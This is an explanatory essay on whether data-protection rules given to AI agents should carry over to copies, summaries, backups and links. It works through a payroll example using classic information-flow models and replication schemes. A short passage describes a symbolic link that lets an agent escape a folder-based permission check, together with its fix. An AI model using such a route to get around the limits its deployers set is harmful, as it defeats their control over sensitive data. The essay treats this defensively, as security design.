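# Confidentiality, integrity and availability rules for AI agents: which protections should follow copies

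## Three kinds of protection, and what counts as a copy

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands, query databases and send messages for a user. The people who deploy agents set limits on them, many of which protect data. For example, they may tell an agent not to disclose a customer record, change a configuration file or lose a database. In ordinary work, the agent may then duplicate a file to try something out, condense it into a report, or save a spare version overnight in case something goes wrong. Each of these steps creates an object that the person who set the limit did not mention, and the agent has to decide whether the limit covers it.

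In computer security, protecting data means protecting its confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. How a limit applies once there is more than one copy depends on which of these it protects. Suppose an agent works in a company's finance department with payroll.csv, a table of employees, their teams and their salaries. Its user has given it three rules: do not disclose payroll.csv, do not edit it, and do not let it get lost.

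### The three protections

"Do not disclose payroll.csv" is a confidentiality rule, which means that certain people or systems must not learn certain information. *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of security properties that draws on published standards, defines confidentiality as the assurance that information does not reach unauthorised persons, processes or devices, whether in storage, processing or transit. The inclusion of processes matters for agents because a second program that reads the salaries without permission breaks the rule even if no person ever looks at them.

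An edit lock, such as "Do not edit payroll.csv", is the simplest kind of integrity rule. It prohibits changes to one particular object. Sayar and colleagues include a file's attributes, such as its name and extension, in file integrity, along with its contents. On that reading, an agent that renamed the file payroll_old.csv would break the lock even if it changed none of the salaries. Integrity rules can also restrict where data comes from. For example, if payroll.csv may hold only figures that the personnel department has approved, the agent may edit the file but may not paste in a number from an unsigned e-mail.

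"Do not let payroll.csv get lost" is an availability rule, which means authorised users must still be able to get the file when they need it. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, which defines these terms for federal agencies, describes availability as timely and reliable access to information and use of it. Availability can fail even when a good copy exists, if restoring it takes too long. *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of ransomware that encrypts much of a hospital's data. The hospital can restore the data from a backup within a few days, but meanwhile it cancels or postpones surgery. The EDPB treats this as a high risk to patients and expects the hospital to notify both the regulator and the people affected.

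The triad is a somewhat untidy convention. In *Security Science (SecSci)*, a textbook on the mathematics of security, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) try to rebuild it from two distinctions, one between data flows and requests for resources, and the other between good events and bad ones. Confidentiality then means that bad data flows do not happen, integrity that good data flows do happen, and availability that good requests for a resource succeed. Nothing in the triad requires a system to refuse bad requests for a resource. Pavlovic and Seidel call this requirement authorization, and they advise readers to treat the triad with some skepticism. An edit lock seems to be a form of authorization, since it refuses requests to write to a file but doesn't restrict where the file's information travels. People usually class the lock under integrity, which does no harm as long as nobody expects it to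 follow the data as a confidentiality rule does.

### Copies, derivatives, backups and links

Copying raises these questions for data far more than for physical things. Pavlovic and Seidel distinguish the two by noting that a person can both copy data and give them away, but can only give a physical thing away. If Alice hands Bob her door key, she no longer has it. If she sends him a digital key, they both have it, and any rule she made about "the key" now has to account for two objects.

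In the payroll case, the agent produces three new objects. The first is a duplicate, payroll_test.csv, which it makes to test a script that calculates bonuses. The duplicate is a copy in the strict sense, meaning a separate object that had the same content as the original when the agent made it. Later edits to one file do not change the other.

Next the agent writes a summary of average pay by team. This is a derivative, meaning anything made from the original that carries some of its information. Extracts are also derivatives, as are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that software can search it by meaning. Derivatives vary greatly in how much they reveal. The average salary of a team of forty reveals little about any one member, but the average for a team of one is that person's salary, and either member of a team of two can work out the other's salary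 by doubling the average and subtracting their own.

The third object is a nightly backup, a copy that the company keeps so that it can restore the original. A backup may be byte-for-byte identical to the test duplicate, but people rely on it for a different purpose. Filling payroll_test.csv with invented salaries is part of the agent's job, but doing the same to the only backup would leave the company with nothing to restore from. Backups also go out of date, so by late afternoon last night's version lacks that day's changes.

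One of these objects is usually the authoritative copy, the one that people and programs rely on. At first that is payroll.csv. But the status depends on use, so it can move to another file. If someone points the payment software at payroll_test.csv, the software will pay employees the amounts in that file.

A hard link gives an existing file a second name without copying it. According to the Linux man-pages' *link(2)*, the manual entry for the system call that creates hard links, both names refer to the same file, with the same permissions and ownership, and nobody can tell which name was the original. On Windows, too, several paths can lead to a single file, and a change made through one is instantly visible through the others, according to Microsoft's technical documentation, *Hard links and junctions*. An agent that edits payroll.csv under a second name has therefore edited payroll.csv,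 and the lock applies without any rule about copies. A hard link is also a poor backup. If someone deletes one name, the other still opens the file, but a bad overwrite through either name spoils the only content.

A symbolic link, or shortcut, records the location of another file or folder. Lecture slides from UT Austin on permissions for agents give an example of how such a link can defeat a careless check. An agent that is allowed to work inside a folder called /repo asks for exports/latest, which appears to be in that folder but is a symbolic link to /private/payroll, outside it. If only the name is checked, the request is allowed. The remedy on the slides is to follow the link first and then compare the real location with the boundary.

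### A first answer

Applying each of the three rules to each of the three new objects raises nine questions. For confidentiality, one question is whether a contractor who cannot open payroll.csv may see the test duplicate. For integrity, one is whether the agent may change a salary in that duplicate. For availability, one is whether the summary would count as a surviving version if the original were lost. A first answer is based on how many copies each rule covers, though evidence may correct it.

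Confidentiality covers every copy. An unauthorised reader must not learn the salaries from payroll.csv, the duplicate or the backup, and a single leak breaks the rule. An edit lock covers only the locked file, so payroll.csv must stay as it is, but the agent may rewrite the duplicate, which is normally the reason for having one. Availability requires at least one good copy that authorised people can reach in time.

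Cryptographers set out the contrast between "every copy" and "at least one copy" decades ago, in work on how to keep a spare of a secret key. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, imagine an owner who stores the key s in n safe deposit boxes. If v₁ is the content of the first box, v₂ of the second and so on, then

v₁ = v₂ = … = vₙ = s.

The owner can recover the key even if n − 1 boxes are destroyed, but a thief needs only one box to compromise it. Suppose each box independently has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed. With three boxes, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, and the chance that all three copies are destroyed is 0.01³, or one in a million. Each extra copy improves availability and weakens confidentiality, while the edit lock does not depend on n.

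Keeping whole copies causes the conflict, but data can be kept in several places without it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, noted that keeping a single well-guarded copy is the most secure arrangement but highly unreliable. His solution divides the secret into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it while k − 1 reveal nothing. With five pieces and k = 3, the owner can lose two and still recover the secret, and a thief who obtains two learns nothing. None of the pieces is a copy in the sense used here, since none has the content of the original. An ordinary backup command, however, makes a whole copy, so an agent that runs one creates the conflict.

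European regulators apply the same split. In another of the EDPB's examples, a burglar steals a USB stick that holds an encrypted backup of personal data. The organisation may not have to report the theft if the encryption is state of the art, the decryption key is safe, and it can restore the data from other backups in good time. The first two conditions concern the stolen copy, because confidentiality has to hold there too, and the last concerns the copies that remain. If someone later compromises the decryption key, the organisation must report the theft, however many backups it still has.

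The answer for the edit lock looks like the weakest of the three. It depends on the user caring about payroll.csv itself, but the user may really be worried about employees being paid the wrong amount. If the payment software reads whichever file in the folder is newest, an edited duplicate does the damage the user meant to prevent, even though payroll.csv is unchanged. The position on derivatives is also unsettled. "Every copy" clearly includes the backup, but whether it includes the summary depends on what a reader could work out from the averages.

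### Why the verb does not settle the kind

An agent can't tell from a rule's wording which kind of protection the rule is meant to provide. For example, "Do not delete payroll.csv" normally protects availability, but people often order a deletion to protect confidentiality. In one EDPB example, a human insurance agent receives a spreadsheet by e-mail and finds that faulty settings let him see the details of some two dozen customers who are not his. The company corrects the file, sends it again, and asks him to delete the earlier message and confirm the deletion in writing. The EDPB classes the incident as a breach of confidentiality alone. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the American standards agency NIST, similarly treats wiping storage media as a way to keep sensitive information confidential, by making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort.

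The same delete command can require an agent to treat copies differently, depending on the user's purpose. If the user wants payroll.csv deleted because nobody should see the salaries any more, the agent has not finished until the duplicate and the nightly backup are gone too. If the user only wants to free disk space, removing the one file is enough, and destroying the backup would be a serious mistake.

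Official definitions also disagree about how to classify destruction. The EDPB places the destruction of data under availability, while the U.S. Code places improper destruction under integrity, next to improper modification. Both choices are defensible, since destroying a file both alters it and makes it unavailable. A more useful test is whether the harm would go away if an identical copy were safe somewhere else. It mostly would for a finance team that needs the salary figures on pay day, so in that case the rule protects availability. An auditor who needs that very file as evidence, with its dates and history intact, would still be harmed, so the rule works more like an edit lock. If the harm is that outsiders might read the salaries, another copy makes it worse.

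### Rules as text about a named object

Agents often have little more than a rule's wording to go on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for working on files and software, users write standing instructions in a plain text file that Claude reads at the start of each session. Anthropic's documentation calls these instructions "context, not enforced configuration". A line such as "never disclose payroll.csv" therefore reaches the model as a sentence with a file name in it, and nothing links that sentence to the duplicate, payroll_test.csv. Users can also tie an instruction to particular paths, so that it loads only when Claude works with a matching file. An instruction tied to payroll.csv would not load in a session where the agent opened only the duplicate.

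Claude Code also has permission rules that the software enforces whatever the model decides, and these too are patterns over path names. They handle links well because, as Anthropic explains, a ban applies if either the requested name or the file behind it matches. Whether a rule covers a copy depends on the copy's name. A ban on a bare file name matches that name in any subfolder of the directory that the rule governs, so a ban on editing payroll.csv would also block edits to test/payroll.csv, a copy the agent made in order to edit it. A ban on reading payroll.csv would miss payroll_test.csv, where the salaries are just as secret. Neither rule would match the summary of pay by team, which is saved under a different name.

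## Formal models of confidentiality and integrity: what passes to derived data

Claude Code's permission rules match file names, so a rule for payroll.csv does not cover a summary of it. Better patterns would catch more copies, but the problem is inherent in access control, which only checks whether a person or program may open a particular object. A program that passes the check can save the contents under a new name, average them or paste them into an e-mail. Li, Mao and Zdancewic point out in *Information Integrity Policies* (2003) that access control does not limit how a program uses the data after reading the file.

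Researchers began working on this problem in the 1970s, largely for the American military. Their answer, information-flow control, was to label data and require anything made from it to carry a label at least as strict. For confidentiality, this works roughly as one would hope, but for integrity it works in the opposite direction.

### Clearances and the star property

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report that the MITRE Corporation prepared for the US Air Force, started from the way governments handle paper documents. Every object has a classification, such as secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as the projects it concerns. Every subject, meaning a running program that acts for a user, has a clearance and its own set of categories. A subject s may have access to an object o only if

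clearance(s) ≥ classification(o) and categories(s) ⊇ categories(o).

Bell and LaPadula call a system secure when every current access meets both conditions. They prove that a system that starts secure stays secure if the labels do not change and every new access meets the same conditions.

The proof leaves a gap when data is copied. Suppose payroll.csv is secret, the staff newsletter is unclassified, and an agent with a secret clearance has both open. If the agent adds a salary to the newsletter, the newsletter keeps its unclassified label, so every access still meets the conditions and the whole company can read the salary. Bell and LaPadula saw this danger and noted at the end of their report that a system must stop a subject from appending information to a file with a lower classification.

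They closed the gap in their second volume with a rule called the *-property (star property). Bell (1974) explains the reasoning in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the series. A subject that can read a higher file while writing to a lower one might move content from the higher to the lower. The lower file's real sensitivity would then differ from its recorded level, and the system could no longer control who learns what. Bell therefore gives each subject a current level. The subject may read objects at or below that level, append to objects at or above it, and have full write access only to objects at exactly that level.

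Under this rule, an agent reading payroll.csv can save a copy or summary only in places at least as secret as that file. The rule checks where the agent writes and ignores the content, so nobody has to identify copies. This also makes it crude, because it blocks harmless writes such as adding the canteen menu to the newsletter while payroll.csv is open. Bell exempts trusted subjects, but only if someone has shown that they will not mix information from different levels. That would be hard to show for a language model, whose output may draw on anything it has read in the session.

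File names can need protection too. Bell describes a file whose name is secret, so the folder listing it needs its own label. An agent that posts a directory listing containing redundancies_june.csv discloses information even if it never opens the file.

### The join rule

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), put these ideas into a more general form. In her model, information flows from one object to another whenever the information in the first affects the value of the second. Copying a file is a flow, and so is sending a message or calculating a total. Each object belongs to a security class. The relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of a result that draws on several inputs. If a program computes a value from a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and stores it in b, security requires

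class(a₁) ⊕ class(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Most of the model's structure follows from requiring consistency. If salaries may flow from payroll.csv to a duplicate, and from the duplicate to the newsletter, they may also flow straight from payroll.csv to the newsletter, because copying twice has the same effect as copying once. So if the direct flow is forbidden, the model also forbids any chain of intermediate copies that an agent could use to get around the rule. Similarly, the class of a result must be at least as strict as the class of each input, since otherwise a program could add zero to a secret number and obtain an unprotected copy. It should also be no stricter than that requires. The operator ⊕ is then the least upper bound, or join, of the input classes, and the classes form a lattice.

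The join is easiest to see when the label is simply a list of permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, work through such a case for AI agents. A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. If an agent writes a summary that draws on both, its permitted readers are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may not read the summary because it might reveal something from the second document, and D may not because it might reveal something from the first. Each extra source can remove permitted readers but never add them. A report that draws on twenty files from different departments may end up with no permitted readers, even though each file has several.

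Finer labels reduce this problem. Denning describes a database that holds names in one class and the corresponding salaries in another, so it can control access to names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. A company could then give the canteen a list of names from payroll.csv and give an outside pay consultant a list of salaries, while only the finance department saw the two together. With a single label on the whole file, the list of names would be as restricted as the salaries.

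The join doesn't depend on what a calculation does to its inputs, because Denning assumes that the class of a result depends only on the classes of those inputs. An exact copy of the salary column, the average pay of forty people, and a column of salaries multiplied by zero therefore all get the same label.

Labelling only new files would also miss some disclosures. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to zero if a is zero and otherwise leaves b alone. If b did not start at zero, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program wrote nothing. She calls this an implicit flow. In the payroll case, a user might ask an agent to leave a note in a shared folder if anyone earns more than 200,000. A colleague who knows about the request and finds no note learns that nobody earns more than that, although there is no file to label.

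### Noninterference

Noninterference states the goal of all this labelling exactly. In the version that Li and colleagues give, a program f takes a secret input a and a public input b, and it produces a secret output c and a public output d. The program is noninterfering if, for all secret inputs a and a′,

f(a, b) = (c, d) ⇒ f(a′, b) = (c′, d).

If the public input stays fixed, replacing the secret input with any other may change the secret output but must not change the public output. A person who sees only the public output therefore learns nothing about the secret input.

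Noninterference is a very strict standard. Suppose the salaries are the secret input and the list of who belongs to which team is the public input. A program that publishes the size of each team passes, because changing a salary does not change a headcount. A program that publishes average pay by team fails, because any raise changes the average, whether the team has one member or forty. A program fails if a reader could learn anything about the salaries from its output, however little. If "every copy" means everything that noninterference protects, it includes all summaries that depend on the salaries, which is probably more than the company wants.

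### Integrity looks back to the source

Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), another MITRE report for the Air Force, addresses sabotage, whereas the earlier reports addressed disclosure. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many unimportant programs read but that military logistics would depend on in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but hardly anyone should be able to change it, and a single secrecy label cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore gives subjects and objects a separate integrity level, which for objects reflects the damage that improper changes could do.

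In his strict integrity policy, where il(x) is the integrity level of x,

s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and
s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Biba's integrity rules are the confidentiality rules with the inequalities reversed. A subject may read only from objects at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself. The limit on writing prevents direct sabotage, and the limit on reading prevents indirect sabotage, in which an honest program does damage because someone has fed it bad data. Biba proves that if information can pass from o₁ to oₙ₊₁ through any chain of readers and writers, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁), so bad data can spread only to objects at the same or a lower integrity level.

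Li and colleagues distinguish confidentiality policies, which constrain who can read data and where it will go in future, from integrity policies, which constrain who can write to data and where it came from in the past. Their noninterference formula applies unchanged to integrity if "secret" is replaced with "tainted" and "public" with "untainted". It then requires that tainted inputs do not affect untainted outputs. They also apply the formula to availability, to ensure that dependable results do not rely on undependable inputs, but consider it insufficient for that purpose.

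If an integrity label lists everyone who may have influenced some data, a file made from Alice's and Bob's figures gets the label {Alice, Bob}. This list grows as sources combine, while the list of people allowed to read the data shrinks. With only two integrity levels, trusted data combined with untrusted data gives untrusted data, which is the rule Kolluri and colleagues use for agents.

So confidentiality protection for payroll.csv extends to the duplicate, the backup and the summary made from it, while integrity protection extends to the e-mails and spreadsheets from which someone might copy a figure into it.

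The symmetry between confidentiality and integrity isn't perfect, though. Purdue University's course slides *CS590U Access Control* point out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a trusted number a and returns a − a. The flow rules accept the program because it uses only trusted input, but its answer is always zero. Such a mistake is harmless to confidentiality, since ruining a secret only makes it safer, but it is the kind of failure that an integrity rule should prevent. They therefore suggest treating untrusted code as a tainted source. By the same reasoning, the label on a file that an agent writes should reflect how far people trust the agent as well as the files it has read.

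### Integrity labels and edit locks

Li and colleagues begin with a textbook list of meanings of "integrity", which includes data being accurate, consistent, unmodified, and modified only by authorised people. An edit lock keeps one particular object unmodified. An integrity label records how far data can be trusted, given the sources that influenced it. The lock and the label may have the same effect on the original file but behave differently once a copy exists.

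Suppose payroll.csv has integrity level 2, because the personnel department has approved its contents, and the agent has level 1. Under Biba's strict policy, the agent may read payroll.csv, since 1 ≤ 2, but may not modify it, since that would require 2 ≤ 1. This matches the user's instruction not to edit payroll.csv. The agent then copies the file to payroll_test.csv. The copy can have level 1 at most, because the agent may not write to anything higher. The agent may therefore edit the copy, even replacing every salary with an invented one.

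However, the edited figures cannot return to payroll.csv. That would pass information from an object at level 1 to an object at level 2, and Biba's theorem rules out every chain of transfers that does this. The agent can't avoid this restriction by asking a more trusted program to merge the files, because a program at level 2 is not allowed to read the duplicate.

The main weakness of an edit lock is that the payment software may read the edited duplicate. The strict policy prevents this because the software, at level 2, cannot read payroll_test.csv. A lock by itself is closer to what Biba calls the ring policy, which controls what subjects may modify but lets them read objects at any level. The ring policy is more flexible, but it requires each trusted program to check its own inputs.

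The duplicate has the lower level from the moment the agent creates it, even while it is still identical to payroll.csv. The label means that someone less trusted than the personnel department has had the chance to change the figures, not that they are wrong. If payroll.csv were later lost, the company would have good reason to check the duplicate's figures before paying anyone.

A system can also label data without protecting it from changes. In another of Biba's variants, a less trusted subject may write to a more trusted object, and the object's level then drops to match. He notes that this does not prevent improper changes but does make them apparent. If the agent overwrote payroll.csv under such a system, the file would be accurately marked as low trust, but the approved salaries would be gone. That might be enough for someone tracing an error later, but not for the user who asked the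 agent not to edit the file.

Whether "integrity" passes to copies therefore depends on whether it means the edit lock or the integrity label. The edit lock applies only to payroll.csv, while the integrity label passes to everything made from the data. The label limits what people and programs may use the derived data for, but it doesn't stop the agent from editing it.

### Valid states and authorised procedures

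In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that this line of work had neglected what businesses need. They thought earlier research had favoured confidentiality because of the defence establishment's needs, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which describes a meeting held that October. Clark and Wilson proposed an integrity policy built on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

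A company's accounts can be wrong even if every figure comes from a trusted source, for example if an authorised clerk enters the same raise twice. In the Clark-Wilson model, users may change important data only through procedures certified to keep it valid. The system records which user may run which procedure on which data. A payroll clerk might be allowed to run "record an approved raise" on payroll.csv but not to open the file in a text editor.

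Li and colleagues express this in symbols. Let φ(a) mean that data a is valid. For payroll.csv, it might mean that each employee appears once, no salary is negative and the total matches the ledger. A procedure f preserves validity if, for every a,

φ(a) ⇒ φ(f(a)).

If validity is easy to test, a system can enforce it by running f and keeping the result only when φ(f(a)) holds. Otherwise, the file stays in its previous valid state, a.

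Under this approach, how a copy is used matters more than where it came from. A test duplicate may need to contain negative salaries to check whether the bonus script handles them, which does no harm while the duplicate remains a test file. If someone makes it the authoritative copy, every condition on valid payroll data applies to it, whatever its name. Separation of duties also offers a sensible way to bring good changes into the original. The agent can prepare them in the duplicate, and someone in the personnel department can review them and then run the certified procedure on payroll.csv.

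Certification is the weak point. Li and colleagues note that a security officer or system custodian usually does it by hand, which is slow and error-prone in a large system. An agent that writes a new script for every task would add to the certification backlog, unless it worked through a small set of procedures that people had already checked.

### Loosening a label

Without a way to lower them, labels only become more restrictive, which is known as label creep. Denning describes systems in which an object's class never falls, even when new contents have completely replaced the old. In one of them, a process takes on the combined class of all the files it has opened. Under that rule, an agent that opened payroll.csv in the morning would put the salary label on its notes from an unrelated meeting in the afternoon. Integrity has an equivalent problem. Biba warned that, where levels can fall,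 careless behaviour would eventually bring every subject and object down to the lowest level anyone had touched.

The remedy for confidentiality is declassification, an authorised loosening of the label. The decentralized label model, which Myers and Liskov developed for systems whose users do not fully trust one another, determines who may authorise it. As Li and colleagues explain, each owner of the data attaches a separate list of readers, and only people on every list may read it. Suppose a pay report has the label

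{personnel: Ana, Ben; finance: Ana, Carla}.

Only Ana may read it. If the finance department adds Ben to its list, he may read it too, because personnel already allows him to. Finance can't admit Carla by itself, since she isn't on personnel's list and each owner may loosen only its own restriction. An agent acting for finance has the same limit. The model doesn't protect against an owner's bad judgement. Li and colleagues give the example of an administrator who mistakenly declassifies their own password, a change the automatic checks would accept.

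Declassification makes sense because a confidentiality label covers more than the rule is meant to protect. The company wants to keep individual salaries from people with no legitimate reason to know them, so the personnel department can reasonably release the average pay for a team of forty, even though that average inherits the salaries' label and releasing it violates noninterference. Releasing the average for a team of one would break the rule, because that average is one person's salary.

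A minimum team size doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the company publishes an average of 50,000 for a team of forty in May. One person leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and in June the company publishes an average of 49,500 for the remaining thirty-nine. Anyone can then calculate

40 × 50,000 − 39 × 49,500 = 69,500,

which is the salary of the person who left. Each average looked harmless when the company released it. Whether a derivative is safe to release can depend on what readers already have, and an agent looking at one summary may not know that.

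Kolluri and colleagues reached a similar view when they designed an agent that carries these labels. They did not let it request a general declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, a person approves the specific action that would send the data out. They do allow a general step for integrity, where the user vouches for a piece of untrusted data and the agent then treats it as trusted.

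That step is endorsement, which means raising an integrity label, with authorisation, after a check. In the payroll case, someone in personnel could compare the edited duplicate with the list of approved raises and endorse it. Its figures may then flow into payroll.csv. The endorsement should apply only to the version that person checked, so if the agent edits the duplicate again, the label should drop again.

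An endorsement is also only as reliable as the check behind it. Li and colleagues describe a short program that accepts a number from anyone, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and returns it with Alice's full endorsement. The check guarantees that the returned number isn't negative, which may be enough for some purposes, but it is no evidence that the number is anybody's correct salary.

### Two simple rules

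This is a lot to ask of someone who just wants to instruct an agent. It would be much easier to tell the agent either that copies inherit none of the original's protections or that they inherit all of them.

The rule that copies inherit nothing protects neither confidentiality nor integrity. If the agent copies payroll.csv to notes.csv, a contractor who may not open the original can read every salary in the copy. A figure from an unsigned e-mail would lose its untrusted mark as soon as the agent saved it in a new file, and could then go into payroll.csv as if it had come from the personnel department. The rule is right for the edit lock, which a copy should not inherit.

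"Copies inherit everything" rightly protects the salaries in the duplicate and the backup. But it also locks payroll_test.csv, so the agent can't put in the invented salaries that the test needs, and it keeps the average for a team of forty as secret as the full table indefinitely. Its treatment of integrity labels is dangerous. If the duplicate inherits payroll.csv's mark of approval, it will keep that mark after the agent changes the figures, and the payment software won't reject it. The join rule avoids this mistake because it trusts a file only as much as the least trusted influence on it, including the agent that wrote it. A cautious version of "copies inherit everything" would therefore pass on restrictions but not marks of trust.

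There is a good case for making the join over all inputs the default for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues describe it as a conservative over-approximation. It will restrict some data unnecessarily, but it will account for every sensitive source if the original labels are right. This matters with a language model, since it is hard to tell which of the documents it has read influenced a particular sentence. Wrongly publishing data also does much more harm than wrongly withholding it. A manager can ask the personnel department to release a team average that an agent wrongly withheld, but nobody can undo the publication of a salary.

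The default depends on someone being available to loosen labels. Otherwise, label creep will gradually make the agent's work unusable. If that person receives too many requests, they may start approving them without reading, and much of the benefit of caution would be lost.

The argument is much weaker for an edit lock. If the agent wrongly edits a duplicate, payroll.csv is still there and the agent can make another copy. A wrong edit can do lasting harm if other software has started to rely on the duplicate, or if the duplicate contains work saved nowhere else. The agent can often check for both before editing, and if it can't, it can easily ask the user.

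## Formal models of availability: how copies serve the rule

A copy of payroll.csv helps enforce the rule "do not let payroll.csv get lost", although it is also one more file to keep confidential. This availability rule is harder to enforce than confidentiality and integrity rules. Myers points out in *Integrating End-to-end Security and Fault Tolerance* that a system can often prevent a security violation by halting just before it happens, but halting doesn't help anyone who needs the data. An agent that refuses every request will never disclose or edit payroll.csv, but the file will still be lost if its disk fails, unless someone has already put a copy somewhere that won't fail at the same time.

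### Availability as a list of failures

Zheng and Myers, in *End-to-End Availability Policies and Noninterference* (2005), extended the decentralized label model to cover availability. They count an output as available if it will eventually appear, even if it is incorrect, because correctness is a matter of integrity. They name the failures that would make the data unavailable, whereas engineers often measure availability as a probability of failure. A failure may involve a host (a computer that stores or processes the data), a power supply, an administrator's account, or an attack from a thousand machines.

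Two operators combine these failures. The expression power ∧ ups stands for the main power supply and its backup failing together, while root ∨ power stands for a failure of either the administrator's account or the power supply. An availability policy gives its owner's name, followed by the failure that the owner is prepared to accept as a reason for losing access. For example,

Alice : h₁ ∧ h₂

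means that Alice requires her file to be available unless hosts h₁ and h₂ both fail. Storing the file on both hosts satisfies the policy, because one working host is enough to supply it.

Alice requires continued access to the file, and keeping two copies is one way to provide it. Zheng and Myers note that storing the file only on a third host, h₃, also satisfies the policy if Alice's own assumptions imply that h₃ will not fail.

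The same notation shows why copies have the opposite effect on confidentiality. With a copy on each host, Alice loses the file only if both hosts fail (h₁ ∧ h₂), but the file leaks if either host fails to keep it secret (h₁ ∨ h₂).

### Copies and computed results

Zheng and Myers give each piece of data a label with three parts, ⟨C, I, A⟩, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a program adds two values with labels ⟨C₁, I₁, A₁⟩ and ⟨C₂, I₂, A₂⟩, the sum has the label

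⟨C₁ ⊔ C₂, I₁ ⊓ I₂, A₁ ⊓ A₂⟩.

In this model, a higher policy is a stronger one. The join (⊔) of two policies is the weakest policy at least as strong as both, and their meet (⊓) is the strongest policy no stronger than either. The sum must therefore have all the secrecy that either input needs, as under Denning's join rule, but it can have only the integrity and availability that both inputs support. Some later papers, including one that Myers co-wrote, rank less available data higher, so join and meet swap there, but the reasoning is the same.

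Suppose an agent calculates bonuses from payroll.csv on h₁ and attendance.csv on h₂. It needs both files, so it can't produce the bonuses if either host fails. If each host independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of having no bonuses is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If each host instead holds a copy of payroll.csv, the company can use either copy, so it loses access to the file only if both hosts fail. The chance of that is 0.01², or 0.01 per cent, which is about 200 times smaller.

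Once the agent has saved the bonuses in a file, people can use that file without its inputs, but it doesn't replace them. A derivative counts towards availability only for the information that people can recover from it. If payroll.csv is lost, an export of the whole table to another format would therefore count as a surviving version of the salaries. A summary of average pay by team would not, because nobody can use it to pay forty people their individual salaries.

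Availability can also depend on integrity. Zheng and Myers describe a short program that loops while a number i is positive and then outputs i. Anyone who can make i positive can stop the output from appearing, even though i itself remains available. Their version of noninterference therefore requires that, if all the highly available inputs are present, two runs with the same trusted values eventually produce equally available outputs. An earlier formula by Li, Mao and Zdancewic did not account for whether a program finishes, which Zheng and Myers consider unsuitable for availability. For payroll, a "good copy" has to be usable as well as present, because a backup with a malformed salary may be useless on pay day if the payment software hangs when it reads that row.

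### Reading from several copies

The benefit of several copies depends on how people and programs read them. An agent might ask the main server for payroll.csv and use last night's backup if the server doesn't reply within thirty seconds. Zheng and Myers model this as a race, which returns whichever value arrives first. The result is available if either source is, so its availability is the join of the two. They observe that a race trades integrity for availability. Someone who can slow the main server can make the agent use yesterday's salaries without being able to edit either file.

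The agent could instead read both copies and proceed only if they match. This makes an altered figure easier to detect, but the agent now needs both copies, so availability falls.

Mondal, Algehed and Arden (2022), in *Applying consensus and replication securely with FLAQR*, built a small programming language around this choice. Its "select" operation returns a value if at least one of two replicas supplies one, so if one host fails, the other alone determines the result. Its "compare" operation returns a value only if the replicas match, so neither host can determine the result alone, but either can prevent a result.

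Programmers can combine the two operations. In one of the FLAQR examples, a bank keeps account balances on three hosts and accepts any balance that two of them report. This is a simple form of quorum replication. A quorum is a group of hosts whose agreement is enough to go ahead. Myers (2014) notes in *A Language-Based Approach to Secure Quorum Replication* that quorum replication can improve integrity and availability together.

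*Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust* (Sheff, van Renesse and Myers, 2014) analyses the two extremes for three hosts, which are accepting the fastest reply and requiring all three replies to match. The table adds the two-out-of-three method and assumes that each host independently has a 1 per cent chance of not replying.

| How the agent reads three copies | No answer if | Chance of no answer | Dishonest hosts needed to force a wrong answer |
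|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first reply | all three hosts fail | 0.0001% | one |
| Accept any two matching replies | two or more hosts fail | about 0.03% | two |
| Require all three replies to match | any host fails | 2.97% | three |

The chances in the table cover only silent hosts. With either matching method, a host that sends a wrong value can also leave the agent without an answer.

Mondal and colleagues prove a general version of the middle row. If a program that needs m matching replies from n hosts passes FLAQR's checks and still fails, more than n − m hosts must be at fault. When two of three replies must match, that means at least two hosts. A system with a single host can tolerate no failures.

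Comparing copies can show that something is wrong without showing which copy is wrong. When two values differ, FLAQR records that at least one host is at fault but may not identify which. Similarly, if an agent finds a difference between payroll.csv and its backup, the cause may be today's approved raises or damage, so the agent should keep both files until someone finds out which.

Matching copies are also weaker evidence than they look. Mondal and colleagues describe a programmer who means to compare Bob's balance with Carol's but types Bob's variable twice. Bob's value always matches itself, so his host alone can determine the result, even if Alice's and Carol's hosts both return a different value. An agent makes much the same mistake if it checks a backup against a duplicate it made from that backup. Comparing copies can reveal a later change to one of them, but if payroll.csv contained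 a wrong salary before anyone copied it, every copy will have the same wrong figure.

### Damaged and outdated copies

An agent that counts files may count a damaged file as a backup, because the file still takes up space and appears in a directory listing. *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (Waye, Buiras and colleagues, 2017) presents Clio, a system for keeping data on untrusted servers. Clio encrypts and signs data before storing it. If someone alters the stored bits, the signature no longer matches, and Clio treats the entry as missing. Waye and colleagues therefore class this kind of corruption as an attack on availability.

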